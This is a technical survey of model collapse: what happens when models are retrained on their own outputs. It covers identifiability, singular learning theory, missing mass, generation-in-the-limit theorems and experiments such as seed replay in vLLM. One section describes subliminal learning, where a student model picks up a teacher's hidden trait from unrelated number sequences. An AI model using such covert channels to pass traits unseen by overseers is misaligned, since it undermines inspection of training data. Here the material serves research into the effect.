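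Under pure maximum likelihood, rescaling is harmless because the data determine the product uv and the loop carries it forward. But developers usually add weight decay, which changes what the loop does by penalising the sum of squared weights. Among all pairs with uv = s, the smallest value of u² + v² is 2|s|, so a squared penalty on the two weights is an absolute-value penalty on the slope s.

Suppose the slope is the product of two weights, u and v, and each round has unlimited data and minimises half the squared error plus 0.005(u² + v²). Every round then subtracts 0.01 from a positive slope, so a slope of 1 reaches zero after a hundred rounds. If the developer instead fits the slope s directly and adds 0.005s², each round divides the slope by 1.01, which leaves 0.37 after a hundred rounds. Both models contain the same functions and both penalties are squares, so the redundant weight alone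 determines whether the slope reaches zero.

### A logistic curve and a one-unit network

Chatterjee and Sudijono compare two models of how an outcome depends on one number x. The logistic model, which has two parameters, is

f(x) = e^(α+βx)/(1 + e^(α+βx)).

The other is a network with a single hidden unit, which shifts and stretches the same curve:

f(x) = γ + δ e^(α+βx)/(1 + e^(α+βx)).

The two additional parameters make the network non-identifiable. The network outputs 1/2 for every x if (α, β, γ, δ) = (0, 0, 0, 1), and if γ = 1/2 and δ = 0, whatever α and β are.

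At α = β = 0, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its four parameters are δ/4, δx/4, 1 and 1/2. Three of these don't depend on x, so their effects are indistinguishable in the data, and the Fisher matrix has at most rank 2 instead of 4. For the logistic model at the same point, the derivatives are 1/4 and x/4, and the matrix is invertible as long as x varies.

Yet the network has an advantage in the first fit. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that if the average outcome depends on x at all, the best-fitting network of any standard feedforward architecture captures some of that dependence. They also prove that for every smooth model that is locally and strongly identifiable around a constant function, there is some relationship between x and the outcome for which the best fit is that constant.

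Suppose x is a standard Gaussian, and an event has probability 0.55 when x is more than about 0.67 from zero and 0.45 otherwise. The best logistic fit in squared error is 1/2 everywhere, because a curve that only rises or only falls gains on one side what it loses on the other, and its range is fixed. A one-unit network can predict about 0.55 to the right of 0.67 and about 0.48 elsewhere. Under replacement with unlimited data, the logistic model, which is identifiable, loses the whole relationship in the first fit and produces fair coin tosses from then on, while the non-identifiable network preserves part of the relationship in every round.

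### Testing the assumptions for accumulated data

Barzilai and Shamir's theorem for accumulated data assumes a distinct distribution for every parameter, the same possible outcomes under every parameter, smoothness, and a Fisher matrix whose eigenvalues stay above some λ₀ > 0 near θ*. They write that neural networks mostly satisfy these assumptions, at least approximately, but their examples support this for only two of the four.

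The possible outcomes are the same for all weights in a standard language model. Its last step, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. (A developer who cuts off improbable tokens during sampling loses this property.)

The theorem's smoothness condition requires three derivatives. Networks with smooth units have them, but ReLU networks don't have them everywhere because a ReLU has a kink at zero. With a finite vocabulary and a limit on text length, only finitely many texts are possible, so for smooth networks all the derivatives have finite bounds in any small ball around θ*. Barzilai and Shamir add that weight decay helps by keeping the weights small. But the theorem's constants depend on these bounds, which may be enormous for a large network.

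Distinctness fails because reordering or rescaling a network's units can change its parameters without changing its function. Taking the quotient or deleting the duplicates solves this problem. One can choose an order for the units and a scale for each, then study the remaining coordinates.

Barzilai and Shamir give no argument that networks satisfy the condition on the Fisher matrix. Their proof relies on this condition most directly, because it uses the matrix's inverse to find how far each new batch moves the estimate. The condition fails everywhere in the original weights of a ReLU network. Removing duplicate weight settings, which give the same function, can restore it if the network needs every hidden unit to compute that function. Chatterjee and Sudijono cite a 1996 result of this kind by Kenji Fukumizu, which guarantees an invertible Fisher matrix for networks that satisfy a condition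 called irreducibility.

An invertible matrix can still have tiny eigenvalues. Chatterjee and Sudijono describe a long-standing conjecture that most eigenvalues in deep networks are close to zero, while a few are extremely large. In Barzilai and Shamir's proof, the bound on the distance between weights contains the factor 1/λ₀, so an eigenvalue of one millionth multiplies the bound by a million.

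Estimation error can move the weights far along a nearly flat direction with little effect on the output distribution. In a direction with eigenvalue λ₀, the large-sample variance of the estimate is 1/(λ₀n), and the resulting Kullback-Leibler divergence is about λ₀/2 times the squared error. The average contribution to the divergence is therefore about 1/(2n), whatever λ₀ is. These approximations hold only when the sample is large enough.

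The theorem also assumes that some θ* produces P* exactly, but human-written text is unlikely to follow the distribution of any network in the family. From the second round on, part of the training data comes from a network in the family, but the accumulated pool still contains the human-written text.

### Singular points that merging cannot repair

Some points remain irregular even after each set of equivalent weights is merged into a single point. One example comes from the functions δ tanh(βx), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The function is zero everywhere whenever δ = 0 or β = 0. These pairs form a cross in the parameter plane, and Redner's quotient turns the cross into one point.

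When δ is small, the function is close to zero, but its shape can be anything from an almost straight line (β near 0) to an abrupt step (large β). Each shape is a different direction in which the model can move away from zero. In a regular family with two parameters, these directions fill a plane, so the sum of any two is also a direction in which the model can move. Here, tanh(x) and tanh(5x) are both such directions, but their sum is not, because it isn't a multiple of any single tanh curve. The family therefore has a sharp tip at zero, and no change of coordinates gives it an invertible Fisher matrix there.

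Neural networks break the identifiability conditions when the true function needs fewer hidden units than the model contains. An extra unit can have an outgoing weight of zero, in which case its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. It can also have the same incoming weights as another unit, in which case only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output.

A simple family shows what this does to maximum likelihood. Suppose that data are points in the plane, Gaussian with variance 1 in each direction, and that the mean must lie on either the horizontal or the vertical axis. The true mean is at the origin, where the axes cross. Maximum likelihood takes the average of the sample, keeps the coordinate that is larger in absolute value, and sets the other to zero. Its expected squared error is

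(1 + 2/π)/n ≈ 1.64/n,

compared with about 1/n when the true mean is far out on one of the axes. Near the crossing, the estimate follows whichever axis the noise favours. With a thousand perpendicular axes instead of two, the error would be about 12/n.

Rynkiewicz (2013), in *Asymptotics for Regression Models Under Loss of Identifiability*, proves a corresponding result for a single least-squares fit of a network with superfluous hidden units. Under regularity conditions, the error of the fitted function still shrinks as 1/√n, but the reduction in the sum of squared errors no longer follows the usual chi-squared distribution. It converges to the maximum of the square of a Gaussian process, a collection of correlated Gaussian variables, one for each direction in which the function can change. Taking this maximum is the continuous version of choosing the largest coordinate. Losing identifiability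 therefore makes the first fit less accurate by a constant factor, but the fit remains consistent as n grows.

### What replaces the classical rates

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies such models in general. In a regular model with d parameters, the expected divergence of the fitted distribution from P* is about d/(2n). Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, also called the real log canonical threshold.

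λ can be defined by the volume of the region of parameters whose distributions have a divergence from P* below ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2) in a regular model. In a singular model it shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, and λ is at most d/2 if the family contains P*. For the model with slope uv and a true slope of zero, the region consists of all pairs (u, v) for which |uv| is below a multiple of √ε, so λ is 1/2 although the model has two parameters.

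Murfet and colleagues explain how the error depends on the estimation method. A Bayesian learner that averages the predictions of all parameters, weighted by their posterior probability, has an expected divergence of about λ/n. Maximum likelihood has an error of about C/n, where C comes from the maximum of a Gaussian process, as in Rynkiewicz's result. Both λ and C equal d/2 in regular models, but C is generally larger than λ in singular models. In small networks, Murfet and colleagues found that even averaging over the weights of only the last one or two layers, with the earlier layers fixed, gave more accurate predictions than a single best fit.

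The learning coefficient also depends on P*. A simpler true function usually has a smaller λ, because more settings of the weights produce it. This affects the Bayesian version of the loop, where each learner samples one parameter from the posterior, because Griffiths and Kalish showed that the distribution of models in that loop eventually matches the prior. If u and v are uniform between −1 and 1, the slope uv is within 0.01 of zero with probability of about 5.6 percent. If the slope itself is uniform over the same range, the probability is 1 percent. The long-run distribution of models therefore depends on how many settings of the weights produce each function, even when the possible functions are the same.

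The error after T rounds of replacement can't be estimated as λT/n or CT/n by analogy with the Gaussian mean, because λ and C are constants for one particular source of data. After the first fit, the data come from a fitted network instead of the simple function behind P*. The superfluous units in that network usually have some effect on its output, and its constants may be different.

No published theorem appears to cover repeated maximum likelihood in singular models. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) lists data that are not independent and identically distributed among the open problems for a recent extension of Watanabe's theory. Accumulation produces such data because each batch depends on the ones before it. The stability theorem of Bertrand and colleagues doesn't cover this case either, because it requires the likelihood to curve in every direction at θ*.

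In the example with two axes, the estimated mean under replacement follows a random walk along the axes and can switch from one to the other only near the origin. Each fit adds about 1/n to the expected squared error, plus an extra amount when the estimate is within a few multiples of 1/√n of the origin. The fraction of fits that land there shrinks over time, so after T fits the total is T/n, as for the regular Gaussian mean, plus a term of order √T/n.

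Under accumulation, the average of the pool can lie off the axes, but the model that generates the next batch is always the nearest point on an axis. Moving the pool's average towards that point never takes it farther from the origin, so only the sampling noise can increase the expected squared error. That error is at most

2(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)/n,

which stays below 3.3/n forever. In this case the conclusion of Barzilai and Shamir's theorem survives even though its Fisher condition fails. With a thousand axes the same argument gives a bound 500 times larger, so it doesn't settle the matter for networks, which have a continuum of directions at every superfluous unit.

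### What the outputs determine about the inside

A developer who needs only samples may not care about the weights, but others do, such as researchers who look inside a model for signs of what it represents. They usually study representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes before producing its output.

In a language model, the last representation of a context x is a vector f(x), and each token y has a vector g(y). The probability of the token is proportional to

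exp(f(x)·g(y)).

The probabilities depend on f and g only through the dot product of f(x) and g(y), so doubling the first coordinate of every f(x) and halving the first coordinate of every g(y) changes none of them. More generally, any invertible linear transformation of f can be cancelled by a matching transformation of g. Adding the same vector to every g(y) also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

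Roeder and colleagues proved that there are no other ambiguities under a condition called diversity. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) explain that this condition requires the vectors f(x) and the differences between the vectors g(y) to span the whole space. GPT-2 can easily meet it because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. If two models that meet the condition have representations of the same dimension and give the same probabilities in every context, their last representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, whatever their architectures. Their earlier layers may still differ completely.

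An exact copy would therefore preserve anything that a linear function can compute from the last representation. But training never produces an exact copy, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that an approximate copy guarantees much less. For any tolerance, they construct two models whose Kullback-Leibler divergence is below that tolerance but whose representations are far from linearly related.

The construction starts with a model in which each context has one token that is clearly the most probable. A second model exchanges the positions of the token vectors and moves each context's vector along with its most probable token. Each context keeps the same most probable token, but the other tokens are arranged differently around it. Lengthening all the token vectors makes that token's probability approach 1 in both models, so the divergence between the models goes to zero while their context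 representations remain as different as before. Nielsen and colleagues observed a similar effect in CIFAR-10 classifiers, some of which had similar accuracy but quite different representations. In their experiments with artificial data, wider networks tended to be more alike.

The difference between the two models lies in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, to which the divergence gives almost no weight. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), the same group considers the logits instead, the scores f(x)·g(y) before the softmax. They prove that models with similar logits do have similar representations. If no probability falls below τ, the average squared distance between the logits is at most

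4(log τ)²/τ

times the divergence. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes this factor at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 23,000, so the bound is useless in practice.

Training a successor by maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predecessor's output distribution and its own, but the successor can match those outputs closely and still lose internal structure. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments, models trained to match a teacher's probabilities under this divergence lost some concepts that could be decoded linearly from the teacher's representations. Matching the teacher's logits preserved these concepts better.

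### Traits that pass through unrelated outputs

A successor can also inherit more from its predecessor than the training data seem to contain. Cloud and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the animal and trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. The student came to prefer the same animal, an effect they named subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), students of a teacher that preferred cats sometimes gave answers such as "Purrfect!" as well as naming the cat as their favourite.

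A student that matched the teacher on every possible prompt would share its favourite animal. But the training data contains only numbers, which cover a small part of the teacher's behaviour. Models with any favourite animal, or none, could write such numbers, just as many coefficient vectors fit a regression with too few examples. The starting weights and the training method determine which of these models the student becomes.

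Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation concerns a teacher and a student that start from the same weights θ₀. Suppose that the teacher takes one small gradient step, Δ, that strengthens a trait. The student then takes one small step to match the teacher's outputs on unrelated prompts. To first order, the student's step is proportional to FΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix for those prompts. The overlap between the two steps is

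ΔᵀFΔ,

which is never negative. The student's step therefore strengthens the trait too, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the unrelated outputs. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that this argument covers only a single step from the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that the directions stay aligned during longer training.

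The argument also holds if the student starts from a copy of θ₀ with its hidden units in a different order, because training proceeds in the same way with the units relabelled and produces the same function. Rescaling the units does affect training, so two students can begin with the same distribution, train on the same data and still develop differently. For the ReLU unit above, a small gradient step changes the slope uv in proportion to u² + v², which is 13 for the weights 2 and 3 but 18.25 for the equivalent weights 4 and 1.5.

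Researchers disagree about how much the teacher and student must share. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they need the same starting weights, because otherwise a shift in the numbers wouldn't correspond to the same trait in the student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can also pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. One would expect this if training on broader data made the result depend less on the starting weights.

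Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the requirement with small language models that differed in controlled ways. They counted a transfer as clear if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. For the Pythia models, which have 160 million parameters, the results were:

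| What teacher and student shared | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The effects in the last two rows are small, but they occur far more often than expected by chance. Sharing starting weights therefore strengthens transfer but isn't necessary for it. In a second group, the OLMo models, clear transfer occurred in 48 percent of runs for pairs that shared only the training corpus and 37 percent for pairs that shared only the starting weights. Some transfer even occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures.

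The training method matters less than some earlier work suggested. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect only with low-rank training, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. But Tang and colleagues also observed it in Pythia when they trained all the weights with ordinary gradient descent.

To look for the signal in the numbers themselves, they counted how often the biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built new sequences by drawing every number independently with these frequencies. In Pythia, these artificial sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer, so much of what the students learned from was an ordinary statistical property of the outputs. With OLMo teachers and students, the artificial sequences produced only 5 to 36 percent, so most of the signal there was in something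 other than these frequencies.

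## Rare events and languages too large for any sample

The classical theorems hold the number of parameters constant while the sample grows, so every parameter eventually gets plenty of data. Language would not fit this assumption even if a network's redundant weights were removed, because a larger corpus also contains new names, words and phrases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even the n-gram model with a two-token context has about 125 trillion free probabilities, so a corpus of a trillion tokens contains only one token for every 125 of them.

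*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the missing mass of a sample as the total probability of everything that doesn't occur in it. The missing mass is therefore the probability that the next draw from P* is something new.

Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but the Good–Turing estimate comes close. It is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If 30 words out of 1,000 occur once, about 3 percent of further words will be new. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is off by no more than

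1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For a million words and γ = 0.05, that is about half a percentage point.

### A vocabulary with a Zipf tail

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law: the i-th most common word has a probability proportional to 1/i^β, for some β above 1. The smaller β is, the more probability lies in the tail. With β = 3/2, the most common word has a probability of 38 percent and the hundredth most common has 0.04 percent.

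A word with probability p is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Summing p(1 − p)ⁿ over all words gives the expected missing mass, which is the total probability of the words absent from the sample. It is about 0.94/n^(1/3), or 9.4 percent for a sample of a thousand words and 0.94 percent for a million, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data.

Suppose a developer fits this vocabulary by counting, without smoothing, and trains each new model only on the last one's output. The first model gives probability zero to the unseen words, and every later batch loses more. The survival odds of single words, added up over the vocabulary, show how much. After t rounds of resampling, the surviving words cover as much of P* as a fresh real sample of sₜn words, where s₀ = 1 and

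sₜ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−sₜ).

For batches of 1,000 words, this gives:

| Rounds of resampling | Real sample with the same coverage | Probability under P* of the missing words | Good–Turing estimate from the latest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 words | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 632 words | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 158 words | 17.4% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 19 words | 35% | 0.01% |

As the actual loss rises, the last column falls because the surviving words become common and few of them occur only once in a batch. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) warn of this in *NOVA*, which analyzes AI systems that retrain on their own discoveries. In such a loop, Good–Turing estimates how much of the current model's distribution the batch missed, not what earlier rounds lost.

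### Models that never assign zero

The 2023 Language Log post *Alan Turing's revenge?* attributes model collapse to poor probability estimates for unseen events. Dividing a word's count by the sample size gives unseen words a probability of zero. Alan Turing and his colleagues met the same problem while breaking Enigma messages. Their solution takes some probability from observed events, a "belief tax", and reserves it for unseen ones. Without an accurate tax, the post argues, repeated training will inevitably lose the tails of the distribution.

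A softmax network gives every word a nonzero probability, so it loses rare words only gradually, though the probabilities it gives them may still be wrong. We can estimate the total probability of unseen words from the sample, but not how it is divided among them. A network may sensibly rate a plausible new surname above a random string of letters, but that preference comes from the network's design and from similar words, since the surname never appears in the sample.

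Over many rounds, such guesses can replace P*. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and adds 0.01 to every count before computing probabilities from a batch of 1,000. The additions total 100, so each round moves the distribution, on average, one eleventh of the way towards equal probabilities for all words. After seven rounds it is about halfway there on average, although no word ever has probability zero.

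A fixed reference distribution can protect the tail. Avestimehr and colleagues study a loop that favours outputs the system has already accepted. On its own, this preference compounds without limit, as selection by users does. If each update also pulls the model towards a fixed base distribution, the log-ratios can shift by at most ηL/λ, where η is the strength of the preference, L the largest difference in scores and λ the strength of the pull. When this limit is 1 and the loop starts at the base distribution, every output keeps at least 37 percent of its base probability, and a Zipf tail keeps its exponent. The surviving tail is the base distribution's, so it matches P* only if the base was accurate there.

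### Scaling curves that flatten

In their 2024 work on scaling laws, Dohmatob and colleagues analyse a learner that memorises the answer to every question it has seen and fails on all others. Its test error is exactly the missing mass. If the questions follow Zipf's law but the generator of the training data never produces any beyond rank k, the error after n examples is of order

n^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1)).

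The second term doesn't depend on n. With β = 3/2 and k = 1,000, the learner never sees 2.4 percent of the questions, and its curve flattens after roughly k^β, or 32,000, examples. A developer may cut the tail deliberately, by blocking improbable tokens during sampling, but a finite training set has a similar effect. A generator that has seen only a million examples reaches about rank 10,000.

Lowering the temperature to τ makes the tail thinner without cutting it off, because β becomes β/τ. At a temperature of 0.9, reducing the error tenfold takes about 2,200 times as much data, compared with 1,000 times if the temperature isn't lowered.

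For repeated training, Dohmatob's group adds the loss from the finite sample once per generation. With samples of equal size, this would multiply the error by about 11 after ten generations. That greatly overestimates the error for plain resampling, because successive rounds mostly remove the same part of the tail. In the table above, the missing probability after ten rounds is only 1.85 times its initial value.

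If a share r of the examples is real, the plateau ends at about k^β/r examples, or 1.6 million for r = 0.02. The error then falls as if only the real examples counted. Adding rare examples helps only if they start right where the synthetic data stop. If they start at rank 2,000, the training data leave out ranks 1,001 to 2,000, which hold 0.7 percent of the probability.

The group also fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on Wikipedia text and then on its own continuations of that text. Extra data helped less in each generation, but mixing in 2 percent of the original text largely restored the benefit. Because the group sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and blocked the least likely tokens, the test can't distinguish the effect of finite samples from the effect of deliberately suppressing unlikely tokens. Unlike a question with one right answer, text can have several possible continuations,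 and a fixed share of distorted synthetic text then leaves a permanent error in their probabilities.

### The best that any estimator can do

A more careful estimator could avoid some of this damage. In *Model non-collapse*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2025) examine how much can be avoided for distributions over m symbols. In round i, the estimator receives a batch of nᵢ samples. Each sample is real with probability rᵢ and is otherwise drawn from the previous estimate. The estimator keeps every batch and knows each rᵢ, but not which samples are real. Kanabar and Gastpar study the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error any estimator can guarantee.

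If each sample were labeled as real or not, the minimax squared error would be proportional to 1/Σnᵢrᵢ, where Σnᵢrᵢ is the expected number of real samples. Without labels, it is proportional to 1/Σnᵢrᵢ² under most conditions. The extra factor of rᵢ arises because the estimator, like Bakshi and Chakraborty's correction, divides by the real share rᵢ, which magnifies the sampling noise.

The lack of labels increases the error by at most a constant factor if the share of real samples stays above some positive constant, but that factor can grow without limit if the share shrinks to zero. For example, if the number of real samples per round grows as t while their share falls as 1/√t, labels would reduce the error by a factor of order √t.

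Turgeman and Tirer's developer treats all samples alike, so a pool of a million samples at r = 0.1 was equivalent to only about a hundred real ones. Kanabar and Gastpar's estimator gets the equivalent of about 10,000 real samples from a pool of that size, and labels would raise this to 100,000. Most of the slowness therefore came from treating all samples alike, but to avoid this the developer must know r and keep a record of every earlier model.

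Squared error is also insensitive to losses in the tail. In the Zipf example with a thousand words, the unseen words hold 9.4 percent of the probability but contribute only about 0.00003 to the squared error, because each is so rare. Kanabar and Gastpar's upper bound on the sum of the absolute differences is √((m − 1)/Σnᵢrᵢ²). With 50,000 symbols and an effective sample of 10,000, this is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because the sum can never exceed 2. They caution that their lower bounds need an effective sample comparable to the number of symbols, and no corpus is that large when the symbols are whole sentences.

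### Identifying a language and generating from it

In 1967, E. Mark Gold developed a theory of when a learner can work out a language from examples. The theory doesn't use probabilities. A language here is a set of strings. An opponent secretly picks a language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings in any order, each at least once. After every string, the learner guesses which candidate it is. If all its guesses are correct from some point on, it has identified the language in the limit.

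*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses sets of integers to show why this is often impossible. In a simplified version of the argument, the candidates are the set of all integers, the set of integers from −1 upwards, the set from −2 upwards, and so on. The opponent reveals −1, 0, 1, 2 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 upwards", which it must eventually do because that could be the answer. The opponent then reveals −2 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−2 upwards". If the opponent repeats this with −3, −4 and so on forever, it reveals every integer, so the answer is the set of all integers and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

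The candidates in this example are all different, and the complete stream determines which one is right. The example is the set-based counterpart of an identifiable family without a consistent estimator.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan then set an easier goal, generation in the limit. From some point on, the learner must produce only strings of the language that the opponent has not yet revealed. With the integers, the learner can always name a number larger than any it has seen. They prove that one algorithm can achieve this goal for every countable list of infinite languages. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) observes that the algorithm may never produce some strings of the language.

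### When outputs return as examples

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) adds self-training to this game. In each round, the opponent may reveal either a string of the true language or any earlier output of the generator, even an invalid one. The generator can recognise its own outputs but isn't told which are valid.

Whether replay does harm depends on what counts as success. Uniform generation sets one number of distinct examples, the same for every language in the class, after which the generator may make no more mistakes. In non-uniform generation, this number may depend on the language. Generation in the limit also lets it depend on the order of the examples, provided that every string of the language eventually appears. In proper generation, the generator outputs a whole language from the class, which must eventually lie inside the true one, and the opponent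 may replay any string from it. The table shows whether everything that is possible without replay remains possible with it:

| Form of generation | Finite classes | Countable classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | yes | yes | yes |
| Non-uniform | yes | no | no |
| In the limit | yes | yes | no |
| Proper, in the limit | no | no | no |

Uniform generation remains possible with replay because the generator can wait before producing new strings. The first example must be real, since there is no earlier output to replay. The generator repeats that example until it has seen the required number of distinct strings. These are all real too, because the first example is the only string it has output so far.

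In non-uniform generation, the generator doesn't know how many examples to wait for. One language in Racca's counterexample contains all positive integers. For each n, another contains 1 to n, zero and all negative integers. Suppose a generator needs d examples for the positive integers, and the opponent reveals 1 to d and then only replays the generator's outputs. If the true language is the positive integers, every output from then on must be a new positive integer. But the same stream is also possible if the true language is the one with n = d. The replays keep raising the number of distinct examples, so eventually the outputs must belong to that language too. The two languages share only 1 to d, which the opponent has already revealed, so no new output can belong to both.

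That trick fails for generation in the limit, where the opponent would eventually have to reveal zero and the negative integers. Racca and colleagues give an algorithm, Witness Protection, that works for all countable classes. For each pair of remaining candidates, the algorithm looks for a string that belongs to only one of them and avoids producing it. If that string later appears among the examples, it cannot be a replay, so it is reliable evidence against the candidate that lacks it.

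For uncountable classes, a single replayed string can defeat every generator. In the counterexample, a language contains integers and marker strings, and the length of its longest marker is b. All sufficiently large integers are valid if the integer b belongs to the language, and all integers below b are valid if it doesn't. Another language consists only of markers, so a generator given only markers must eventually produce a new one. When the opponent replays that marker, the generator can't determine whether it belongs to the language, and therefore which integer is b. The opponent can exploit this to cause infinitely many mistakes.

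With replay, proper generation fails even for very small classes. Racca's group showed this with four languages, and Li and Zhang (2026) reduced the number to three in *GenLimitLib*, a library of computer-checked proofs. Let T be an infinite set of strings and a, b and c three further strings. The languages are T with a and b, T with a and c, and T with b and c. Without replay, the generator only has to wait until two of the three extra strings appear.

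With replay, suppose the opponent reveals a string from T and the generator proposes T with a and b. The opponent then reveals all of T as well as a, b and c. The true language could be T with a and c, in which case b was a replay, or T with b and c, in which case a was. The generator needs a language contained in both, but the class has none. Li and Zhang determine exactly which finite classes avoid this problem. For every possible first example, there must be a first proposal that leaves the generator a safe choice. Candidates that contain the same strings outside that proposal look the same under replay, so for each group of such candidates, the class must include a language contained in all of them.

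### Valid strings with the wrong frequencies

None of these forms of generation depends on how often a string occurs. A generator that outputs "a good day", "a very good day", "a very very good day" and so on can produce valid English forever, though it has lost nearly everything about how people write. A model that matches P* except for one invalid sentence in a million never stops making mistakes, so it achieves none of these forms of generation.

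Adding T as a fourth language makes proper generation possible again, because the generator can propose T in every round. It then never produces a, b or c. The equivalent in a probabilistic model would be losing three rare events.

These theorems also assume an adversary much more hostile than ordinary sampling. Racca and colleagues suggest that proper generation might still be possible if the replayed strings were drawn at random, and they leave open what happens when people edit the outputs or the strings come from other models. Their positive results have a drawback too. Witness Protection withholds valid strings so that their appearance in the data is informative, but a model that reproduces P* has to produce those strings at their natural rate.

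## What experiments on neural models show

When each round's data replaces all earlier data, sampling noise alone degrades a model slowly, except on rare words. Yet neural networks often deteriorate visibly within three to ten rounds of training on their own outputs. The faster decline could come from a biased fitting procedure, altered sampling, or a model with too many parameters for its data. Most experiments combine several of these, so it is hard to tell which made the error rise.

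### Nine rounds with a small language model

The best-known experiment, by Shumailov and colleagues, used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) on Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The next model trained on these continuations instead of the articles, and so on for nine generations. They ran the whole sequence five times.

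The experiment measured each model's perplexity on real test articles. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss per token, so a perplexity of 34 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m started at 115, and fine-tuning on real articles lowered this to 34. Training on generated text then raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, to about 62 for the worst models. Even these models predicted the test articles far better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

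In a second version, each generation's training data included a random tenth of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. But these models also made ten passes through their training data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Later generations produced more and more text that is highly probable under the first model, along with some that the first model would almost never produce.

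Shumailov and colleagues' theory attributes collapse mainly to sampling noise, but their models generated text with beam search instead of sampling from their own distributions. Beam search extends the five most probable partial texts at each step and drops the rest. Like a low temperature, this concentrates probability on likely text in every round, even with unlimited data. It therefore explains the growing share of very probable text at least as well as sampling noise does. The improbable text more likely comes from fitting errors. To check whether repeated phrases caused the damage, the team penalised repetition, and perplexity doubled. The penalty also changes how text is generated, so this check does not establish the cause.

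Later models also received information about P* that a closed loop of purely synthetic data would not contain, because every generation's prompts came from real articles and OPT-125m had been pretrained on human text.

### The same random numbers in every round

The theorems about repeated estimation assume that each round's samples are independent draws from the current model. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows that a common way of generating text violates this assumption, and that the violation can destroy a model's variety within three rounds.

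Software for running language models uses pseudo-random numbers to turn probabilities into text, and these numbers depend on a starting value called the seed. For every possible token, the program vLLM draws a number q from an exponential distribution. It then outputs the token with the largest ratio p/q, where p is the token's probability, so each token is chosen with probability p. But if a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch gets the same draws at the same position. If the next round uses the same seed, it gets those draws again.

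A token with a small draw then appears at the same position in many unrelated texts. Averaged over the draws of the other tokens, a token with probability p and draw x appears in a share

exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

of them. With p = 0.1 and x = 0.05, this is 64 percent. If the next model learns that share exactly and meets the same draw again, the share rises to 97 percent, and one round later to 99.9 percent. Averaged over all possible draws x, the share is exactly p, so new draws in each round would cause no systematic change. A replayed seed instead makes the errors of all rounds point in the same direction.

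Liu and Han tested this on eight language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, a filter kept 2,100 of the results, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. The researchers then counted what fraction of the four-word sequences were unique. For two of the models, they tried all four combinations of sharing and repeating the seed. All eight loops started at 98 percent or more, and after three rounds the figures were:

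| One seed for the whole batch | Same seeds in every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| yes | no | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| no | yes | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| no | no | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The rapid loss occurs only when both are combined. In another run, 30 percent of the texts used the replayed seed and the rest used independent seeds. After three rounds, the dominant phrase appeared in 43 percent of the texts with the replayed seed and in none of the others. This is unusually clean evidence because the same model generated both groups and only the random numbers differed.

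The damage spreads from the sampler to the fitted model. Under full replay, one phrase eventually appeared in every text StableLM-2-1.6B generated. When the researchers sampled from the same fitted model with independent seeds, the phrase still appeared in 46 percent of the texts.

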